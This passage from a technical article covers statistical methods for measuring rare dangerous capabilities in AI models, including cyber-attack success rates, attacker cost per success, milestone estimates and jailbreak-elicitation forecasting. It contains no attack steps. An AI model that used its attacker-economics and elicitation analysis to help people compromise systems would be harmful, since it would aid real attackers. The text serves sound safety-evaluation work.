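Growth counts as weak here if the slope is below one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, or 0.3 points over the last doubling. On "The Last Ones", three of five models were still improving faster than this at 100 million tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off after completing few steps, and the newer Mythos checkpoint had done so near the maximum score.

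The slope of score against budget is a poor guide when a capability is barely present. With five runs at one task, a single late pass raises the score by 20 percentage points, and if no run passes, the slope is zero at every budget. A flat line at zero can mean the model has reached its limit or that even the largest budget was too small. Partial credit helps distinguish these cases, since the model may complete more steps as the budget grows even if it never completes an attack.

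Token budgets matter most for long tasks, because a fixed limit cuts those off first. AISI compared the fewest tokens any model needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take, using 78 of its own cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens, an hour-long task took millions, and AISI estimates that a week-long task would take billions. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of AISI's six longest narrow cyber tasks on every attempt. Without that limit, it solved all six on every attempt. AISI keeps the low limit for its trend estimates so that it can compare models over time, but acknowledges that this understates what they can do.

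*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by AISI and the security company Irregular, reports that success rates on cyber tasks grew roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The post suggests that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That would be about 5.4 points per doubling. If the same trend held at lower budgets, the model would score about zero at 1 million tokens, and an evaluator using that budget could miss the capability.

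Larger budgets don't always help. McFadyen and colleagues gained only 0.3 points on HealthBench by raising the budget from 16,000 to 10 million tokens, and 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, by raising it from 16 million to 30 million. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that performance levelled off beyond some number of tokens in every release period it examined, though that number rose over time. A low score is better evidence of weakness if performance has levelled off than if the run was cut short, at least for the harness used.

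### One long run or several short ones

An evaluator with a fixed number of tokens can use them in one long run or divide them among several shorter ones. On "The Last Ones", dividing 100 million tokens into ten runs of 10 million would have produced no completions, since no model finished with fewer than 30 million. With all 100 million tokens in a single run, the newer Mythos checkpoint succeeded around 60% of the time.

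On short questions, several short runs can be more likely than one long run to produce a correct answer. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run with ten runs of a tenth of the length. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions that needs no tools, using ten shorter runs raised the chance of at least one correct answer from 42% to 61%. On the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, that chance rose only from 62.5% to 65.3% on average, and it fell for three of the newer models.

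If one run of 100 million tokens succeeds 30% of the time, then by the pass@k formula, two runs of 50 million tokens each are more likely to produce at least one success only if each succeeds more than 16.3% of the time. An attacker is free to choose either arrangement, so an evaluator who doesn't know which one favours the model has to try both.

McFadyen and colleagues also separate reach from reliability. They count a task as within a model's reach if the model solves it in at least two of five runs, which excludes lucky single successes. The rule is sensible for tracking progress, but it misses most weak capabilities. A task that a model solves 10% of the time would count as within reach only 8% of the time.

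### Expected cost per success

To an attacker who can keep trying, the number of attempts matters less than the price. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes that evaluators report the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number of successful ones. This equals the average cost of a run divided by the success rate. Irregular gives two examples from its own cyber challenges:

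| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost per run | Average cost of a successful run | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit a misused encryption scheme | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Move through a network and exploit a known flaw | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

The second challenge has a higher success rate but costs over four times as much. Irregular argues that a challenge should count as practically solved if the relevant attackers can manage the cost, however low the success rate.

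The expected cost of $224 is an average, and many attackers would pay more. At a success rate of 1.7% per run, $224 buys about 59 runs, which give a 64% chance of at least one success. A 95% chance takes 175 runs and costs about $670.

The cost per success also depends on when the evaluator stops a run. In the second challenge, successful runs cost much less than the average, because failed runs continued up to a limit of 1,000 iterations. If every successful run had succeeded before costing $15, stopping all runs at $15 would have cut the cost per success from $965 to about $350. AISI and Irregular found that cost per success first falls as the budget grows, because more runs succeed, and later rises, because the extra tokens go to runs that will fail anyway. They recommend calculating it at several budgets and looking for the minimum. An attacker's cost per success can therefore be lowest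 at a budget well below the one that gives the highest success rate.

When a model never succeeds, the ratio is undefined. Irregular treats such a result as a likely limit of the model's capability, and asks evaluators to state how much they spent before stopping, since spending $10,000 without a success is much stronger evidence than spending $2. After many runs without a pass, by the rule of three, the expected cost per success is at least a third of the total spent, with 95% confidence, or about $3,300 for $10,000. A's 20 failures would support a much weaker claim. At $10 per run, roughly AISI's average at 50 million tokens, they rule out only expected costs below $72, which is far too low a bound to treat the zero as a capability limit.

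Estimates of cost per success are very unstable when there are only one or two successes. Irregular doesn't state how many runs its figures are based on, but one success in 24 runs would give 4.16%. The exact confidence interval for the success rate would then run from 0.1% to 21%, and the cost per success could be anywhere from $190 to $38,000. Ten successes in 240 runs would narrow the cost range to about $530 to $2,000.

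### When attempts are not free to repeat

Both pass@k and the cost per success assume that a failed attempt leaves the target as it was. Irregular accepts that this is often false for an attacker with one particular target, because a failure may alert the defenders or lead them to close the weakness. Suppose each failed attempt has a probability d of ending the attack in this way. With unlimited money, the chance of ever succeeding is then

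p / (p + (1 − p)d)

If a model succeeds on 1% of attempts and d = 10%, its overall chance of success is 9%, whereas pass@k would approach 100% as k grows. A model that succeeds on 60% of attempts would still have a 94% chance. Against a watchful defender, reliability on the first few attempts therefore matters far more than the price of another attempt. The value of d can't be estimated from AISI's range, because alerts there have no consequences.

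An attacker who doesn't care which organisation they compromise can move on to another target after each failure. Irregular intends its measure mainly for such attackers, groups with limited money that attack many systems. But real systems may be harder to attack than the test, and an attacker may lack the evaluator's harness or have a better one.

Prices also change quickly. Irregular notes that a challenge costing $500 today might cost $50 a year later with no change in what the model can do. It suggests repeating tests regularly or publishing token counts next to the dollar figures, so readers can recalculate the cost at current prices.

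## Can a success rate too low to observe be estimated?

The simplest way to measure a low success rate is to keep running the model until it has passed often enough. After n runs, the standard deviation of the estimate, as a fraction of the true rate p, is √((1 − p)/(np)), or about 1/√(np) when p is small. Since np is the expected number of passes, precision depends on the number of passes. B's three passes give a relative error of about 58%, and reducing it to 10% takes about 100 passes. At a success rate of 0.1%, that requires about 100,000 runs, or about $1 million at $10 per run.

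Evaluators have therefore looked for ways to use the failed runs. A run that fails at the last step has come closer to success than one that fails at the first, but both count as failures in a pass rate.

### Multiplying success rates over stages

In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two methods for estimating success rates that are too low to observe. The milestone method divides a task into stages that the model must complete in a fixed order. The evaluator runs the model many times from the start of each stage, as if it had already solved the earlier ones, and multiplies the stages' success rates.

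Suppose the server task has three stages: identify the faulty service, make it run a command, and find the hidden string. If the model passes each stage 20% of the time, the estimate for the whole task is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%. At that rate, an evaluator who makes 100 complete runs has a 45% chance of seeing no passes. With 100 runs at each stage, the evaluator can expect about 20 passes per stage, and the relative error of the product is 35%. Those 300 short runs amount to about 100 complete ones if the stages are equally long. Reaching the same precision with complete runs would take about 1,000 of them.

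Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, prove that N runs at each stage never give a larger variance than N complete runs, provided that the stage estimates are independent and p is the product of the stage rates pᵢ. The proof comes down to the inequality

Σ(1/pᵢ − 1) ≤ 1/p − 1

In the example, the left side is 12 and the right side is 124.

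But small errors in the stage rates compound. If the model appears to pass each stage 25% of the time instead of 20%, the estimate almost doubles, to 1.6%. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) applies the same idea to single steps, estimating their success rate from a random subset before an expensive run. Over a million steps with no error correction, overstating each step's success rate by one part in a million would multiply the projected success rate for the whole run by 2.7.

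### Counting an expert's help

Phuong and colleagues' other method, expert best-of-N, is for tasks where the model gets stuck. At each step, the harness samples N next actions and sorts them by the probability the model assigns to them. A human expert then picks the first one that seems to make progress. Picking the action in position i counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help, which is 1 bit for the first position, 2.6 for the second and 3.6 for the third. The estimated success rate is 2^(−total bits), which equals the product of 1/(i(i + 1)) over all steps. If the expert picks the first, first and third actions in a three-step task, the estimate is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/12, or 2.1%.

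In the talk *Dangerous Capability Evals*, Phuong describes the hope that bits of help would give a fairly continuous measure, so that evaluators could plot it over time and predict when models will reach a threshold. As a last resort, evaluators can calculate the probability that the model assigns to a human demonstration of the task. This probability can be extremely low because it covers only one exact solution. If a demonstration has 1,000 tokens and the model assigns each a probability of 90%, the whole demonstration has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶.

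### Both methods against measured rates

Højmark and colleagues tested the two methods on ten tasks that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 could solve often enough for their success rates to be measured directly. The tasks had two to eight milestones and involved programming, logic and arithmetic. For each task, they made 100 complete runs and 100 runs per milestone. The expert method is laborious, so they used it for only three runs per task, sampling 16 actions at each step.

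They scored the complete runs in two ways. Under strict scoring, a run passed only if the model submitted the correct value for every milestone, in order. Under outcome scoring, only the final answer counted. Five of the ten tasks show the pattern:

| Task | Measured, final answer only | Measured, all milestones in order | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify and rerun a program | 3% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
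| Debug a program and use its output | 40% | 30% | 36.4% | 5.0% |
| Follow puzzles through folders | 79% | 46% | 39.2% | 0.4% |
| Calculate quantities of freon | 91% | 58% | 55.6% | 0.2% |
| Keep doubling a number | 96% | 96% | 95.2% | 0.4% |

The milestone estimates agreed well with the strict scores, and only one of the ten measured rates fell outside the method's 97.5% interval. That exception, on the program-modification task, could be due to chance, because the upper end of the interval was 0.3%, and a model with that success rate has a 26% chance of passing at least once in 100 runs.

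Under outcome scoring, seven of the ten measured rates lay above the interval. Two were above it by less than two percentage points, which is within the sampling error of 100 runs, but others were far above it. On the freon task, the model gave the right final answer in 91 runs but got every milestone right in only 58 of them. The milestone method had estimated the chance of success by the prescribed route quite accurately, but it did not account for other ways of reaching the answer.

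The expert estimates were too low on every task and had little relation to the measured rates. The program-modification task, which the model solved 3% of the time, got a higher estimate than the doubling task, which it solved 96% of the time. Højmark and colleagues left failed expert runs out of the average, which can only have raised the estimates.

Only one of the ten tasks had a measured success rate below 20%, whichever way the runs were scored. This is hard to avoid, because checking estimates against measured rates requires tasks that the model passes fairly often. The experiment is therefore good evidence that both methods can fail, but weak evidence of how large the error would be at a success rate of 0.1%.

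### What the milestone method assumes

A milestone estimate is comparable with a measured success rate only if every successful run passes through the chosen milestones in the chosen order. In the server example, the model might find a request that returns the hidden string without running a command. If this shortcut adds two percentage points to the success rate, the true rate is 2.8%, but the estimate remains 0.8%. Højmark and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for more complex tasks, because they usually have more solutions.

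The starting states also have to resemble the ones the model would reach by itself. Evaluators can write a solution to the earlier stages or restart from the model's own successful runs. A written solution may make the next stage easier because it is tidier than the model's work, or harder because it is unfamiliar to the model. Restarting from the model's own runs avoids this problem, but if only a few runs passed the first stage, all the second-stage runs start from those few states, so their results are not independent.

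Resources may also carry over between stages. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026), which uses milestones to train models, notes that separating the stages is only approximately valid when an inventory or time limit links them. If a model typically uses 25 of its 30 commands before the last stage, a test that gives it 30 new commands for that stage will overestimate its chances. Højmark and colleagues avoided this error by carrying over the number of messages each run had left.

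If no run passes one of the stages, the product is zero, and the evaluator can only give an upper bound. In Phuong and colleagues' test on the "Implement paper" task, two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten runs at each of four milestones. The campaign limits in the second section are based on these results. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues report that the original Bayesian bound on the chance of completing the task in one attempt was below 1 in 2,700. Their own calculation, which controls the error rate of the procedure instead of starting from a prior, implies a bound of about 1 in 16,600 at 97.5% confidence. Forty failures at the complete task would give a much looser bound of 1 in 11.

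The difference comes from the assumption, discussed in the second section, that the success rates measured at the milestones remain upper limits throughout a run. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite a result from reliability engineering that doesn't need this assumption. If success at one milestone can depend in any way on success at the others, the bound from the same 40 failures rises back to about 1 in 11. A very low bound from a milestone test is therefore only as credible as the claim that the stages don't share a hidden cause.

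### Why the expert method fails, and possible repairs

Højmark and colleagues trace the expert method's bias to its weights. Statisticians often study rare events by importance sampling, drawing from a distribution q that produces the event more often than the true distribution p. Weighting each outcome x by p(x)/q(x) then removes the distortion on average. Choosing actions with an expert's help also makes success more common, but the expert method's weight, 1/(i(i + 1)), depends only on the position i of the chosen action.

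This weight is never more than 1/2. When nearly every sampled action would make progress, the expert's help changes almost nothing and the correct weight is close to 1, but the method still halves the estimate at each such step. On a 32-step task, a model whose first action was always right would get an estimate of about one in four billion. The doubling task has eight milestones, and its estimate of 0.4% is what the method gives when the first action is right at all eight.

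No formula can convert bits into a success rate. Højmark and colleagues imagine adding trivial steps to an easy task, such as printing "hello world" at the end. Each step adds at least one bit but hardly changes the success rate, so with enough of them the easy task has as many bits as a hard one. Bits may still be useful for tracking progress on a single task if the steps and the expert's standards stay the same, but they can't be compared with a measured success rate.

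The expert could instead judge all 16 actions at each step and record the share that would make progress. Multiplying these shares gives a more sensible estimate, but it assumes that the model never recovers from a bad action and that the path the expert selects is typical.

For single answers, evaluators can estimate a very low success rate with importance sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this by creating an unsafe version of the model, sampling answers from it, and weighting each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Suppose the original gives a harmful answer 0.1% of the time and the unsafe version 50% of the time. If all harmful answers have the same weight, 1/500, then 100 samples from the unsafe version give a relative error of 10%, which would take 100,000 samples from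 the original. In practice the weights vary, and the weight of a long agent run is a product of thousands of ratios, so a few runs could dominate the estimate. The evaluator also needs the token probabilities of both models, which outside testers often can't get.

Højmark and colleagues suggest borrowing more from how other fields study rare events. The milestone method already resembles subset simulation, which engineers use to estimate small probabilities of structural failure. *SCARCE* (2026) adapts subset simulation to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and derives the intermediate events from data instead of fixing them beforehand.

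### Forecasting from the prompts that come closest

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead extrapolates from the most successful prompts in a small test. It uses the elicitation probability, which is the chance that a given prompt produces a given behaviour. A prompt that fails every time in a short test may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million. If the behaviour is a specific sentence, the evaluator can calculate that probability from the model's token probabilities without seeing the model produce the sentence.

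The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. It then takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line:

ln(share of prompts with a higher score) = a × score + b

Extending the line to a share of 1/n gives a forecast of the highest elicitation probability among n prompts. The straight line comes from extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many random quantities tends towards one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume it is the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is linear on this scale.

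For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the tenth-best prompt has an elicitation probability of one in a million and the best has one in 10,000. A line through these two points predicts that the best of 10,000 prompts will have a probability of 0.2%, and the best of 100,000 will have 1.7%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a log-normal distribution to all the prompts, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three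 orders of magnitude on average. The average absolute error was below two percentage points because many of the probabilities were tiny, but this is still large for an evaluator who wants to distinguish 0.1% from 1%.

The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

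In a smaller experiment, closer to an ordinary evaluation, they sampled at least 100 answers to each prompt and checked them for a keyword. In three-quarters of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%. But sampling 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts means generating a million answers, so much of the method's efficiency depends on access to token probabilities.

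The longest forecasts in the paper cover three orders of magnitude, and all of them depend on the later prompts coming from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues did not test the forecasts under a changed distribution, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt their prompts to the model. A new harness could make the forecast wrong even if the prompts stay the same, because it may help some prompts more than others. If it made the best prompt in the example ten times as effective and left the tenth-best unchanged, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would rise from 1.7% to 18%. The evaluator would have to measure the elicitation probabilities again in the new harness.

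The forecast is also for the best of many prompts, so the evaluator can't compare it with an average success rate such as B's 6%. The main obstacle in these experiments was the model's training to refuse, so it's unknown whether the same line describes a model that lacks a skill or has to carry out dozens of steps.

Evaluators face a similar problem when they extrapolate pass@k from a few runs per task. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) fits a beta-binomial model to the passes on all tasks to predict success at large k. However, *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) points out that if p is a task's success rate, n runs per task determine only the averages of p, p² and so on up to pⁿ across tasks. For k above n, distributions of p that fit the data equally well can give different values of pass@k, even with unlimited tasks. The beta-binomial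 model gives a single answer because it assumes a particular shape for the distribution.

### Partial credit and difficulty curves

When none of these methods is practical, evaluators can still report partial credit, such as the average number of steps completed. Partial credit distinguishes models that all have an observed success rate of zero, but it doesn't determine their underlying success rates. A model that always stops after step 16 of 32 has the same average as one that finishes half of its runs and fails the rest at the first step. To convert partial credit into a success rate, the evaluator needs to know how likely the model is to complete the remaining steps, which the failed runs don't measure.

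Another substitute is to test easier tasks of the same kind. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* recommends grouping tasks by difficulty, running each task several times, and plotting the success rate at each difficulty level. The curve normally falls from near 100% on the easiest tasks to near zero on the hardest. The model's capability level is the difficulty at which the curve crosses a preset success rate, such as 10%.

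Suppose a model passes 95%, 70%, 25% and 5% of runs at difficulty levels one to four, and none at level five. A straight line between the results at levels three and four crosses 10% at a difficulty of 3.75. This estimate is useful for ranking models, but it comes from levels where the model sometimes succeeds. If the threat requires a level-five task, the evaluator has to extend the curve. A logistic curve through the results at levels three and four predicts a success rate of about 0.8% at level five. At that rate, 20 runs would produce no passes 85% of the time, so the level-five data can't confirm or refute the prediction. The prediction would be wrong if level five required a skill that the easier tasks don't test.

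The 10% threshold also matters. A model that succeeds at level four 5% of the time doesn't reach that level under this rule, although 5% might be enough for an attacker who can make many attempts. With 20 runs per level, a model whose true success rate is exactly 10% would fall below the threshold 39% of the time.

### Checking an estimate where passes are common

Suppose A observes no passes, then runs a milestone test and estimates a success rate of 0.8%. Before comparing this estimate with a measured rate, A should run the complete task on an easier version of the server, where passes are common enough to count, using the same harness, budget and scorer. If A measures 30% there and the milestone method estimates 10%, the model is probably finding routes that the milestones leave out. Multiplying the 0.8% by three would assume that those routes raise the success rate by the same factor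 on the harder server, and A can't check that without observing some passes there.

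## When do two low scores from different harnesses really differ?

The regulator in the opening example has two reports on the same model, with no passes in 20 runs from A and three in 50 from B. Before attributing the gap to the harnesses, the regulator should check whether chance alone could produce it. With Fisher's exact test, we take the total of three passes as given and calculate how likely each split between A and B would be if the harness made no difference. All three would fall among B's 50 runs 36% of the time. Adding the probabilities of the less likely splits gives a two-sided p-value of 0.55, so the two scores are statistically compatible. Against A's zero, B would have needed 11 passes, a score of 22%, for the p-value to fall below the usual 5% threshold.

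Gaps that look much larger can also be statistically insignificant. On AISI's cyber range, the earlier checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed 3 of 10 attacks and the newer one completed 6 of 10, which gives a p-value of 0.37. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, each checkpoint would need about 40 runs for an 80% chance of a significant difference.

### "Detected" against "not detected"

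Evaluators can detect a capability with harness B and miss it with harness A even when the true success rate is the same in both. If that rate is 5%, A has a 36% chance of no passes and B, with more runs, has a 92% chance of at least one, so this result will occur about one time in three. Such disagreements are also common when the numbers of runs are equal. If both evaluators make 20 runs and the true rate is 3.4%, one will detect the capability and the other will miss it half of the time.

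The p-value of 0.55 is also not evidence that the harnesses agree. If A's harness could never produce a pass and B's true success rate was 20%, B would reach the necessary 11 passes only 42% of the time. If B's true rate was 6%, it would do so about once in 6,600 evaluations. An approximate 95% interval for the difference runs from 11 percentage points in A's favour to 16 in B's.

To show that two harnesses agree, an evaluator has to choose a margin in advance and show that the difference between their scores lies within it. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) does this for harnesses, which it calls scaffolds, on tests of model safety. It treats two conditions as equivalent if the 90% interval for their difference lies within two percentage points of zero, and notes that a fixed margin means different things at different baselines. At a success rate of 1%, a two-point margin is far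 too wide, because it would treat 1% and 2.9% as equivalent. With a half-point margin, an evaluator needs about 6,800 runs per harness for an 80% chance of showing equivalence when both true rates are 1%.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK's AISI, proposes a simpler rule. For each model, it takes the narrowest range that contains 95% of the probability after seeing the data. Two models count as different if their ranges don't overlap, and as equivalent if one range lies wholly inside the other. If the ranges only partly overlap, the result is inconclusive.

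The equivalence part of this rule is unsafe for small samples. With uniform priors, A's range is 0% to 13.3% and B's is 1.5% to 15.0%, so the comparison is inconclusive. If A had stopped after ten failures, its range would have been 0% to 23.8%. That range contains all of B's, so the scores would have counted as equivalent even though there was less data.

### Differences, ratios and odds ratios

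Two low scores can be close in percentage points but far apart when compared by odds ratio. The odds of success are p/(1 − p), where p is the success rate, and an odds ratio divides one score's odds by the other's.

| Success rates compared | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% and 1% | 0.9 points | 10 | 10.1 |
| 2% and 6% | 4 points | 3 | 3.1 |
| 50% and 55% | 5 points | 1.1 | 1.2 |
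| 90% and 99% | 9 points | 1.1 | 11 |

Of the four gaps, the first has the smallest difference but the largest ratio. The last has the largest difference and the largest odds ratio, but one of the smallest ratios.

The right scale for comparing two scores depends on the decision. An attacker who can keep trying needs 90% fewer attempts per success, on average, if the success rate rises from 0.1% to 1%, but only 9% fewer if it rises from 50% to 55%. For someone who expects 1,000 attempts and wants to know how many more will succeed, the second change is worse because it adds 50 expected successes, compared with nine for the first. Gringras reports both differences and odds ratios. One of the harnesses lowered measured safety by 7.3 points on average, or about one additional unsafe result in every 14.

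Odds ratios are convenient for statistical models because adding effects on the log-odds scale can't produce a rate below 0% or above 100%. At low rates, they are almost the same as ratios of the rates themselves. Neither can be calculated directly here because A scored zero. A common fix is to add 0.5 to each count of passes and failures, which gives an odds ratio of 3.0 between B and A, with a 95% interval from 0.15 to 61.

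The choice between the probability and log-odds scales can also change which source of variation appears to matter most. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) had three judge models classify 141 answers as safe or unsafe, using five prompts and three sampling temperatures. About 94% of the verdicts were "safe", so "unsafe" was about as rare as a pass in B's evaluation. Disagreement between judges over particular answers accounted for 44% of the variance on the probability scale and 87% on the log-odds scale.

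### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a change of harness halves the success rate. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of runs needed in each harness is approximately

n = 6.18 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two true success rates. Detecting a fall from 50% to 25% takes 43 runs per harness, and a fall from 10% to 5% takes 340. A fall from 1% to 0.5% takes about 3,700, or $74,000 for both harnesses at $10 per run. From 0.1% to 0.05% it takes about 37,000.

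Running both harnesses on the same tasks can reduce the number of runs needed. If each task gets one run in each harness, only the tasks that pass in one and fail in the other help show which harness is better. If there are five such tasks and all five pass in the same harness, the one-sided p-value is 3%, the chance that five fair coin tosses all come up heads. In the best case, where every task solved in the weaker harness is also solved in the stronger one, the evaluator needs about 1,340 tasks instead of 3,700.

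How much pairing helps depends on how much of the variation comes from the tasks. If every task has the same small success rate, the two harnesses will almost never both pass the same task, and pairing doesn't help. A and B have only one task between them, so they have nothing to pair. Gringras ran the same questions in every harness and got narrower intervals when taking the pairing into account than when treating the runs as independent.

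The required precision also depends on whether the conclusion covers only the tested tasks or all similar ones. NIST's *New Report* (2026), a summary of the agency's publication AI 800-3, notes that two models can differ significantly on the tested tasks but not on all similar tasks. The same is true of two harnesses, because one may suit the particular tasks in the test.

### Repeatability and reproducibility

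Even a well-established difference between A and B would not identify its cause. ISO 5725, the international standard on the accuracy of measurement methods, separates two kinds of precision. Repeatability is how closely results agree when the same laboratory repeats the same method on identical material, with the same operator and equipment, over a short time. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when different laboratories apply the method with their own operators and equipment. In the standard, the reproducibility variance is the repeatability variance plus the variance between laboratories.

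If B repeated its 50 runs many times in the same harness, with a true success rate of 6%, its scores would have a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points. If the true rate also varied between evaluators' harnesses with a standard deviation of 4 points, different evaluators' scores would have a standard deviation of 5.2 points. With 5,000 runs each, the standard deviation within a harness would shrink to 0.3 points, but the total would only fall to 4.0.

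An ordinary confidence interval covers only the part of the error that shrinks as questions are added. Messing found that nominal 95% intervals of this kind contained the right value 80% of the time in the safety test, compared with 93% for intervals that included variation from judges and prompts. For ratings of political ideology, the figures were 49% and 93%. In Messing's simulations, the ordinary intervals' coverage got worse as the number of questions grew, because the intervals narrowed around a result specific to one set-up.

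ISO 5725 assumes that all the laboratories follow the same method, and A and B did not. They could learn more by each running the other's harness. If B's harness gives about 6% for both evaluators and A's gives almost nothing for both, the difference comes from the harness. If each evaluator instead gets about the same score with either harness, the cause is more likely to be the model provider, the scorer or the server setup.

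An evaluation can look more repeatable than it is. *ReasonBENCH* (2025) repeated whole evaluations and attributed only about 1% of the variance in results to differences between repeats, and far more to the benchmark, the system, the question and their interactions. But about a quarter of the variance remained unexplained, and that would include variation from a system answering the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time.

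### A model of harness effects

To separate these influences, statisticians write the log-odds of success, logit(p) = ln[p/(1 − p)], as a sum:

logit(p) = model effect + harness effect + interaction + task effect

The model effect is how well the model does in an average harness on an average task. A value of −4 corresponds to a success rate of 1.8%.

The harness effect is the change that a harness makes for all models alike. An effect of +0.7 doubles the odds, so the 1.8% becomes 3.6%. Retrying failed requests might have this kind of effect.

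The interaction is how much better or worse a particular model does in a particular harness than the first two terms predict. If this model handles the harness's tools badly and has an interaction of −0.7, its success rate goes back to 1.8%.

The task effect measures how easy the task is. On a task with an effect of +2, the model with an effect of −4 succeeds 12% of the time in an average harness. A fuller version would account for harnesses that help more on some tasks than others, for example by keeping a longer history in long tasks.

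*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) points out that whether the interaction between model and harness is a nuisance depends on the question. It is useful information when choosing a complete system to deploy, but a source of error when ranking models independently of their harnesses. A regulator worried about attackers who build their own harnesses may care most about the largest interaction anyone can find.

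Suppose that the harness effect and interaction together have a standard deviation of 0.7 in log-odds across the harnesses that competent evaluators might choose. A model with a 2% success rate in a typical harness would then have a rate between about 0.5% and 7.5% in 95% of these harnesses. More runs would not narrow this range, because it describes true success rates. For a model with a typical rate of 50%, the same standard deviation gives a range of 20% to 80%, which is wider in percentage points but has a much smaller ratio between its upper and lower limits.

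The value of 0.7 is an assumption. For comparison, the ranges quoted earlier for two ShellBench models across five finished harnesses correspond to standard deviations of roughly 0.2 and 0.3, and the range for gemma4-31b in Parupudi's experiment corresponds to roughly 0.7. None of these models had a success rate near zero.

ISO 5725 also defines a reproducibility limit, which the difference between two laboratories' results should exceed only 5% of the time. The limit is about 2.8 times the standard deviation, so a standard deviation of 0.7 gives a limit of 1.94 on the log-odds scale, or a factor of about seven in the odds. Even with unlimited runs, two evaluators could therefore report 1% and 6% for the same model without either harness being unusual.

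Sharing a harness helps when comparing two models, because the harness effect cancels out and leaves only the interaction between model and harness. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that, with a single judge model, the smallest difference an evaluator can reliably detect is at least 1.96 × √2 times the standard deviation of the interaction between system and judge, however many questions the test contains. The same algebra applies to harnesses. If the 0.7 combines a harness effect with a standard deviation of 0.6 and an interaction with a standard deviation of 0.36, sharing a harness reduces the factor of seven to 2.7.

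### Attempts to estimate the terms

HiBayES fits models of this form. It mainly uses partial pooling, which moves the estimate for each group of results towards the average of related groups, and moves it further when the group has little data. Luettgau and colleagues designed HiBayES partly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, and say it can compare harnesses as well as models. In arguing for it, they say that if a developer sets a threshold at 25% correct answers, treating a score of 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as risky makes no sense without an estimate of the uncertainty.

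NIST applied similar statistical models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks, to separate differences in difficulty between questions (the task effect) from inconsistent answers to the same question (random variation). One group of language models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems. On word problems about tables, their answers to each question were consistent, but some questions were much harder than others. On problems about logical fallacies, difficulty varied less between questions and the answers to each question were less consistent. The analysis doesn't measure the harness effect.

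Gringras's experiment comes closest to the full equation. Gringras ran six models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and in three harnesses, which gave 60,112 scored results. The choice of harness explained 0.5% of the variance, and the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. Averaged over all models and benchmarks, two of the harnesses were equivalent to direct prompting to within two points.

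The averages hide large differences between models. The third harness, called map-reduce, splits a question into parts, gives them to separate copies of the model and combines the answers. On a test of sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the truth), it raised measured safety by 0.2 points on average, but it lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The harness changed scores partly because splitting a question often removed the multiple-choice options, so the copies were answering a different kind of question. Across individual benchmarks, only 4 of 12 comparisons with direct prompting met the standard for equivalence.

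Gringras also estimated a generalizability coefficient, roughly the share of the variation in the models' overall scores that reflects stable differences between the models rather than test conditions. The estimate was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. Even with 60,112 results, the interval is too wide to tell whether the overall ranking is worthless or fairly good, because the study included only six models and four benchmarks. Gringras concludes that a single composite score shouldn't decide whether to deploy a model. The study measured safety, with success rates far from zero, so its variance shares may not apply to a capability that is barely present.

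### The joint testing exercises

The international network of AI institutes has run three joint exercises to learn how methodological choices affect results. The first two took place in November 2024 and February 2025 (UK AISI, *International joint testing exercise*). The second examined whether models follow safety rules in different languages (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). UK AISI reports that earlier exercises showed that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

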